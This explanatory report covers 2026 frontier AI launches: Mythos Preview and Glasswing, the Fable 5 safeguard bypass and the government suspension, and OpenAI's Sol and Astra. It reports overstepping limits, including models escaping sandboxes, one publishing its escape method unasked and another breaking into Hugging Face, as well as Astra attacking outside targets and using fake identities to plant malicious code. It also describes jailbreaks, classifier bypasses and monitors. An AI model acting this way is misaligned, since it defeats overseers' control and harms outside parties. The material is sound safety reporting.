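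The increase from 22 to 271 came partly from a better model and partly from a system Mozilla had built, which sent copies of a model to search different files, discarded duplicates and passed the results to engineers. Mozilla had already found many flaws this way with Opus 4.6. In April it fixed 423 security flaws in total, after averaging 20 to 30 a month in 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code. The company was hopeful about the longer term. It had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, and the model had repeatedly failed to get past a defence that Mozilla had built into Firefox earlier.

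Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report published on 22 May, states that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 flaws and rated 400 of them serious. Most partners could not yet publish details without helping attackers, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired.

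The open-source work is better documented, but the results are less encouraging. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its open-source findings as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real flaws and 62% were serious. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws, of which maintainers had fixed 75. The Cloud Security Alliance counted 97 fixes among 1,596 reported flaws of all severities. Anthropic had passed on 1,129 of those flaws without checking them. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

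Anthropic gave good reasons for the low number of repairs. It was early in the 90-day period, and some projects repair flaws without announcing it. Anthropic also admitted that it was adding work to an already overloaded system. A volunteer who maintains a small program alone cannot assign a hundred people to the problem the way Mozilla could.

Progress was still slow about five months after the launch. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public record of its findings. The record included 2,736 of the 26,153 findings and listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not explain the difference. Even the higher figure is less than 2% of all the findings, though many of those were minor or still unchecked.

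Garrity doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its checked findings were real, partly because of the withdrawals. Withdrawals were only about 9% of the record, so they do not contradict the claim, but most of the reported findings had not yet been resolved. Garrity's evidence on severity is stronger. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Claude's ratings had looked much more reliable in April, when Anthropic's contractors agreed with them exactly in 89% of 198 reports.

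Slow repair matters more when attackers have capable models too. Carlini and colleagues showed that Mythos Preview could write a working exploit from the public notice of a repaired flaw, without human help. A repair therefore gives attackers a clue about how to break into any computer that still lacks it.

### Who else got in

Human error and a badly configured publishing system made a draft of Anthropic's announcement public before the launch, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that outsiders had also gained access to the model. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private chat group got access on the day of the announcement, partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor.

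A source cited by SiliconANGLE (2026) said the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity. Bloomberg had seen screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems.

The known harm was small, but the group reportedly had access to the model for two weeks before the story appeared. Monitoring designed to detect people writing worms and exploits would probably not detect someone using the model for ordinary work. Because Anthropic had kept the weights, it could at least cut off the accounts.

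Restricting outside access also did not reduce the risks of using the model inside Anthropic. The company reviewed an early version's behaviour for 24 hours before deploying it widely internally on 24 February. It had never held such a review before. In a later test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from an isolated computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic reported that the most severe incidents of this kind all involved early versions, and that further training had made the final version safer.

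### A decision the safety policy did not require

In February 2026, two months before the announcement, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions required the company to decide whether each model needed a particular AI Safety Level, a set of protections against a given danger, so tests that could rule a danger in or out were very important.

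Under the new version, Anthropic must still say whether a model has crossed the policy's thresholds, but it puts more weight on its overall judgment of the risk, which it publishes in regular Risk Reports. If it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must "publish a discussion" of how the new model changes the analysis. Anthropic kept the name AI Safety Level only for groups of existing protections.

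Mythos Preview was the first model to get a system card under the new version of the policy. Anthropic assessed four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned behaviour by the model, and AI that greatly accelerates research. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, and it thought the risk from new biological and chemical weapons would stay low even after a general release. Anthropic covered cyberattacks in a separate part of the card and stated in a footnote that its decision not to release the model did not stem from the policy's requirements.

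Anthropic was therefore more cautious than its policy required. The decision also cost it sales, and outsiders could see this at the time. By contrast, Anthropic described its 2022 delay of the first Claude only afterwards. That makes the 2026 decision better evidence of its intentions. But outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the policy, which also did not specify what would end the restriction, so Anthropic could reverse the decision whenever its judgment changed.

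Anthropic moved from fixed tests to overall judgment because Mythos Preview scored so highly on many of the tests that they could no longer show how dangerous it was. For example, it solved all 35 challenges in one set of hacking puzzles on every attempt. Anthropic acknowledged that it was relying more on the opinions of its staff, which are harder for outsiders to check. It also called it "alarming" that the world was heading towards superhuman AI without stronger ways of ensuring safety across the industry.

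### One model, two versions

In April Anthropic said it wanted everyone to be able to use models as capable as Mythos Preview eventually. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a general release, and on 2 June it repeated that it had not yet developed them. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

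Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards for Mythos 5 and offered it only to a few trusted partners, beginning with those in Project Glasswing. Fortune called the release a considerable step for a company that had first judged such models too dangerous.

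According to The Decoder, Fable 5 used classifiers to detect dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the safeguards did not have to refuse every suspicious request. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities through distillation. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions were unaffected.

This may partly explain how Anthropic went from having no adequate safeguards to a public release in a week. On 2 June it had said that safeguards were difficult to make both strong and precise. If a false alarm only makes the answer somewhat worse, the developer can make the classifiers stricter and accept less precision. This explanation is an inference, and Anthropic may already have been close to finishing the safeguards. In either case, the release relied heavily on the classifiers, because maintainers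 had not yet fixed most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported.

| Date in 2026 | General users | Vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | No access | Mythos Preview, for about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | No access | Mythos Preview, for about 150 more |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| 6 October | Fable models | Three levels of access to several models, including Mythos 5.1 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |

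Anthropic kept this arrangement and let more people apply, except during an interruption that began in June, when the US government restricted the new models. From October, its Cyber Verification Program gave security teams three levels of access, with fewer blocks on their work. Anthropic ran a similar programme for biologists. By November, Mythos 5.2 cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

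The blocks seem to affect ordinary users little outside the restricted areas. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific work and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The same page reports that Claude Opus 5.5, without its safeguards, scored 67.6% on a test of cyberattack skills, higher than the 61.7% of Mythos 5.1. As its other models improved, Anthropic had to control the ability in each of them, not just in one product.

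### Was the restriction justified?

The security specialist Bruce Schneier accepted that Mythos Preview was finding many flaws but denied that it was better at finding them than other models. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust results it would not publish. If he was right that other models were at least as good at finding flaws, withholding Mythos Preview did little to keep that ability from attackers.

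Anthropic conceded part of this from the start. Carlini and colleagues wrote that publicly available models were already very good at finding flaws, and that many software projects could probably find hundreds by running them. Mozilla's work with Opus 4.6, Anthropic's own public model, supports that. But Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6 at finding flaws. In the test on open-source code, it caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds, while Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275. The test did not include other companies' models.

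The stronger reply is that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits than earlier models. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried about its ability to combine flaws into complete attacks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found that the model was a major advance in developing exploits. On this evidence, restricting it makes sense even if cheaper models can find many of the same flaws. But the advantage was probably temporary. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came fairly close to Mythos Preview in the ExploitGym tests, and in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

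Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) reports one technology insider's view that Anthropic's warnings were hype meant to help it corner the market. The announcement did bring Anthropic attention, but the institute's tests and Mozilla's repairs are evidence that the ability was real, and a company can benefit from publicity about a danger that exists. Anthropic also published hashes (short codes calculated from a text) of some of its secret reports, so that it could later prove it had written them by April. A hash would show that Anthropic had not changed a report, but people could judge whether the flaw was real only once they could read the report.

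In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi defended the decision by contrasting it with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had acted on a general fear of what people might do with machine-written text, while Anthropic could point to particular flaws in software that people were using. The post also called Mythos the first model since GPT-2 to start without any public release, but several others did too, including Gopher and the first Claude. The contrast in evidence is fair, though, because Anthropic had working attacks before it decided.

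The restriction may also have saved computing power. Mythos Preview was expensive, and when Fable 5 came out, Anthropic planned to make it a permanent part of ordinary subscriptions only once the company had enough capacity. A shortage in April is therefore plausible, but this does not show that a shortage caused the decision. Anthropic could have rationed the model by price or with message limits, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and if it had only wanted to save computing power, it would have had little reason to give away up to $100 million of it.

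The choice of partners raises a fairness problem. Most of the launch partners were very large companies that already had security teams, and Anthropic alone decided who else could join. Starting with them is defensible, because a fix to a major operating system or browser protects people who never use the model. But a small hospital or software firm with flaws in its own programs had to wait. Anthropic's donations and its scans of open-source code helped some smaller projects, though the scans also made more work for the projects' maintainers.

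Anthropic acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It responded by expanding the programme, letting security professionals apply for access, and working towards a general release. At the launch it had suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and government, might be best placed to do such work in the medium term, but in November Anthropic was still vetting the applicants itself.

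## June 2026: the US government limits two launches

In April 2026 Anthropic decided by itself to keep Mythos Preview from the public. By the end of June the US government had made the company withdraw its next models, and OpenAI had limited access to GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship, at the government's request. Both interventions followed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The government had not finished designing the order's review process, so it did not use it in either case.

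### The executive order

President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. He had planned to sign a similar draft on 21 May but did not because he worried it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the signed order set the limit at 30 days and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

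The order applies to "covered frontier models", those whose hacking abilities pass a threshold. Trump gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop classified tests and set the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass it. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was bad at hacking would not be covered.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could:

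1. ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who would use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the partners get the model. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) points out that a public release usually follows the partner stage, so the total delay can be longer. If the partners also had the model for 30 days, the public would wait 60 days.

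Trump's order sets no minimum length for the review and no limit on how long partners can have exclusive access to a model. It also does not cover what the government may do if it thinks a model is too dangerous, or what happens to a developer that declines to take part. It bars the use of these provisions to create a mandatory licence. Just Security argued that Trump could not have created one anyway without authority from an existing law or a new one passed by Congress.

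Other parts of the order dealt with problems that Project Glasswing had run into. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which repairs were most urgent. This might help overloaded maintainers. The order also required the government to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

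### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and, for trusted partners, the less restricted Mythos 5. Before the launch, it had worked for thousands of hours in total with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers to attack Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

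At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The directive took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off every customer's access to both models. Its other models stayed available.

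A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The government cited national security authorities but did not explain its concern in any detail, and at first it gave Anthropic only verbal evidence. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and told AI companies to consider whether they needed a way to check users' nationality.

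Export controls were poorly suited to the problem. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, which an American could use as easily as a foreigner. The government probably used export controls because it had no law designed for recalling an AI model.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had earlier described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws.

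Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could write it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, also thought the findings showed no risk that other public models didn't already pose. If so, foreigners barred from Fable could still get this ability from other models.

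Anthropic had deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block such ordinary work, along with many other requests that were probably harmless, so that a dangerous request would have to look very innocent to get through. It called this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. In its view, the Amazon researchers had got Fable to fulfil requests within this margin but had not reached the dangerous abilities that the classifiers were meant to block.

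An official who heard only that somebody had bypassed the safeguards could easily have missed this distinction. Developers and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and proposed four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
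| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

The Amazon technique would score very low on capability gain but might score high on ease, since it seems to have needed little more than a plain request. Anthropic had not yet explained how to combine the four scores. In this case it would make sense to give capability gain the most weight, because an easy technique does little harm if it unlocks only capabilities that other models already have.

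Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a strong interest in a reassuring result, but it named the models it used, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the tests. It also reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic blocked one technique, which suggests that officials had also come to see the problem as narrow.

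The best argument for the government is that on 12 June nobody could be sure the technique worked only on easy flaws, so taking Fable offline for a few days while experts checked would have been defensible. Suspending Mythos 5 is much harder to justify. Its partners already had permission to look for flaws, so a way around Fable's safeguards gave them nothing new. The directive took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were using it to repair software.

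### How access returned

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, two weeks after they lost access to it. The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

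Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic described no change to the model itself.

Amazon's researchers had found the bypass before the suspension. Anthropic could probably have trained the classifier while Fable stayed online, though someone might have used the bypass in the meantime. The suspension did give the company a strong reason to hurry.

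Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Anthropic staff would help officials test both. The company would also tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research. It invited outside security researchers to report possible jailbreaks of Fable through HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws.

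### GPT-5.6 Sol starts with selected partners

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day the government approved Mythos 5 for some users. The family consisted of Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities, and that officials had asked it to start the release with a small group of trusted partners.

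OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were participating, but RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the federal government, which implies that officials could reject a company.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) rates all three models High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but not Critical, the company's highest level. Sol found flaws and parts of exploits in Firefox and Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome browser, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

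OpenAI gave its own reasons for a phased release. It thought that Sol was a large step up in ability and that benchmarks could not capture every way people might use it or combine it with other tools. It also wanted to learn whether the safeguards would interfere with legitimate work.

But OpenAI objected to letting the government decide who got access first. It wrote that this process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and defenders who needed them. It called the preview a short-term step and the best route to a wider release within weeks. With Fable still offline, OpenAI also had an obvious reason to avoid receiving a directive itself.

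The government had reason to be interested in Sol. On ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, Sol scored 73.5%, close to Mythos Preview's 74.2%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Sol finished the simulated network attack "The Last Ones" in seven of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview in April. Any argument for giving defenders early access to Mythos Preview therefore applied similarly to Sol.

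OpenAI made the models generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Repairs in Project Glasswing had gone slowly, which suggests that 13 days was far too short for defenders to fix much software, so the preview made more sense as a last test of the safeguards.

### Did the preview change anything?

OpenAI wrote that it had used the preview to attack and strengthen its safeguards with outside experts and trusted partners, but it did not describe any specific fault the partners had found. The two system cards give some clues about what changed.

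The July card includes a new statement near the beginning that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI admitted that the safeguards could also interfere with harmless work, and it let users retry blocked requests on a weaker model. The new statement may reflect changes OpenAI made during the preview, or it may just describe existing safeguards in a new way.

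The model itself probably stayed the same. Several results are identical in both cards, including its scores on medical questions and on resisting prompt injection. OpenAI may have copied the figures without repeating the tests, so the matching results are only moderate evidence.

Much of the safety work had also begun earlier. Four private testing firms got access on 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview, and tested for over a month. Before the general release, OpenAI fixed everything they found. By the time the preview began, OpenAI had also used 700,000 hours of computing to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The most effective jailbreak succeeded in 10% of hacking tasks at first and in none after OpenAI improved the safeguards.

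The UK institute got more worrying results, finding universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits, with little apparent loss of ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before launch, but the institute expected to find more like them.

The institute's results show that the safeguards still had serious weaknesses shortly before the public got the model. A criminal might not be able to break them in a few hours, however. Unlike an ordinary attacker, the institute could read the exact rules and the reasoning of the AI system that checked Sol's answers, and it could see immediately which requests the classifiers flagged.

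The government's treatment of the two companies is hard to reconcile with this evidence. It had Fable withdrawn over a narrow bypass that, according to Anthropic, gave access only to routine work. It then allowed the general release of Sol, even though testers had found universal jailbreaks for it and expected to find more. Officials may have been satisfied that OpenAI had blocked the known jailbreaks, may have had classified information about Fable, or may have responded to whichever report reached them first. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

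### The government's case and its critics

Trump wrote in the order that advanced AI makes the country stronger but also raises new national security considerations. Officials can test a model using classified knowledge of the country's weak points, knowledge that developers don't have. They also don't lose customers when a launch is delayed. An independent reviewer with the power to delay a launch might have stopped Microsoft from testing GPT-4 in India without prior approval.

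Most critics focused on how the government had used its power. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the two cases had confirmed an earlier prediction that the "voluntary" order would in practice require developers to get approval. The Brennan Center (2026) called the Fable ban chaotic and a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of decisions about individual companies, with no clear rules. RANE warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models.

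Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases, since no developer could yet prevent such jailbreaks completely. OpenAI similarly wanted a process that the government could repeat for later models.

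The critics are right that a company will find it hard to refuse a government request when the government has just forced a competitor to withdraw a model. But because both cases happened before the framework existed, they are better evidence of how far the administration was willing to go in restricting models than of how the finished review would work.

### A review with secret rules

The government finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The order had directed agencies to design it with developers, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details just before a briefing on 4 August. Semafor expected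 the framework to resemble the evaluations the government was already carrying out.

Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House reviewed the framework that day with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Three sources told Axios that the White House planned to share the details only with companies that took part (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

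Keeping the hacking tests secret is reasonable, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and avoid the review. That risk does not justify secrecy about how long a review lasts, the grounds for a delay or how to appeal. The Cato Institute (2026) complained that the public would not learn the criteria or the names of the companies and trusted partners.

Secrecy may also favour large companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that critics worried the government might be deciding who got a head start. A small developer that had not attended the briefing would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, wrote that by September a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the government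 to publish the framework, and that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Their case is especially difficult because any review of an open-weight model has to happen before release.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the finished framework voluntary "in name only". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that officials had also told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. The pause removed one of the few ways outsiders could check what government testers had found.

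The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. It was also unclear whether developers that joined could still share their models with other governments. If they could not, the British institute that found the jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 might lose its early access to American models. Major launches have continued, including Anthropic's public release of Fable 5.2 in November. But the public cannot learn how long the government reviewed a model, or whether the review led to any changes, unless the developer discloses it.

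## GPT-6 Astra and the models labs keep inside

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level on the company's scale. As with GPT-4, OpenAI tested the model before launch, released it first to a small group and held back some functions. OpenAI had never said what test result would stop GPT-4's release from going further, but by 2026 it had published a scale of dangerous abilities and promised certain safeguards at each level. Some of these safeguards applied to its own staff, because a model like Astra could do damage before any customer had used it.

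### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI first published this scale, its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, nine months after it launched GPT-4. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

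Each kind of ability has two levels, High and Critical. A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, while a Critical model creates a new kind of danger with "no ready precedent". The table gives the levels for cybersecurity. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and a hardened system has strong defences.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
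| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Have safeguards ready before release and before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

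OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards for each model. Top executives can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the executives.

OpenAI's promise to halt lasts only until it has specified safeguards that it considers adequate, so the company can resume once it has set its own standard and met it. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch welcomed the new attention to misbehaving models inside the company but thought the safeguards were underspecified, because OpenAI generally did not state how sure it had to be that they worked. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI can also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall risk does not rise.

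There was also a dispute about who was applying the framework. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, shortly before the Astra decision. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The month before launch

OpenAI had already slowed development before it knew how dangerous Astra was. In July it disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Astra was not one of them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models while engineers strengthened the isolation and monitoring.

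On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused only the activities involving the model that fell short of its new security controls. This is consistent with the framework if those controls count as the Critical standard, which OpenAI had left unspecified in 2025. But it means that OpenAI was setting the standard and deciding whether it had met it in the same few weeks.

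By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted a large training run for future versions on 28 August.

The 27 days between the first warning and the launch were far fewer than the seven months OpenAI spent on GPT-4, though the comparison is rough because OpenAI now also tests models during development. Outside testers were still short of time. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, had three days with a nearly final version, and the UK's AI Security Institute could not complete some of its planned tests.

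### Was Astra really Critical?

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the score is probably inflated because the model had learned about some old flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a test from 20 newer flaws in the part of Google's Chrome that runs web pages' code. On this test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two zero-days.

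The most direct evidence comes from laboratory attacks on real products. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and let it use up to 64 copies of itself. Experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the official release's defences, so they asked Astra to attack that release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an account with few privileges.

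The security company Irregular got more modest results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never succeeded against a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The framework requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described only two in detail. It seems to have chosen the higher rating out of caution. The rating also advertised the model's power at a launch where OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". But it brought delays and restrictions that a lower rating would have avoided.

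### Who got Astra, and with which functions

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Selected organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity |
| "In the coming days" | ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers, and API developers |
| After a trial with a small group of testers | Members of Daybreak Blue, for advanced cybersecurity work |

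Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* gives the order in which ordinary customers got access. Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* reports that people on the free plan or the cheapest paid plan got none. On 22 September OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and rated both High.

Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the launch to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview. But defenders had about two months with Anthropic's model before the public got a similar one, and only a few days with OpenAI's, which is far too little time to find and repair many flaws. Brockman has spoken of a "defenders window", which OpenAI describes in a policy statement as a limited period in which advanced AI can help defenders. With Astra, the window depended mainly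 on withholding dangerous functions from ordinary customers after they had the model.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra with the standard safeguards completed 2.4% of requests to write an exploit demonstrating a flaw, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Daybreak Blue members would still find some work blocked, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced and less restricted hacking.

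This release was staged more deliberately than GPT-4's, in which access widened largely as fast as OpenAI's computing capacity allowed. The danger is that one good jailbreak would remove the difference between the two groups. Four private firms looked for serious jailbreaks before launch and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI found some in its own searches and blocked them.

### The safety results

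OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far, meaning the most likely to do only what its users and developers intended. The table compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol. A honeypot is a tempting target that testers plant to see whether a model will attack something outside its task.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful hacking requests disguised by a jailbreak | 91.5% | 59% |
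| Attacked a honeypot during very hard hacking tasks | 0% | 55.4% |
| Tried to get round a warning or a denial of access | 19% | 64% |
| Obeyed hidden instructions at least once in 15 attempts | 8.5% | 27% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work, under the default rules | 3% | 8% |
| Falsified data in Apollo's simulated research task | 0.17% | 36% |

OpenAI also simulated how its own staff would use Astra. It took 54,218 past tasks from Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue each one. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. When another model was given a real and a simulated continuation and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. A perfect simulation would have been chosen 50% of the time, so this one was fairly realistic.

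The British institute's results were less reassuring. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the exercise. In some cases it invented identities and made useful contributions to an open-source project so that it could slip in malicious code later. When the instructions ruled out internet use more clearly, Astra went after outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

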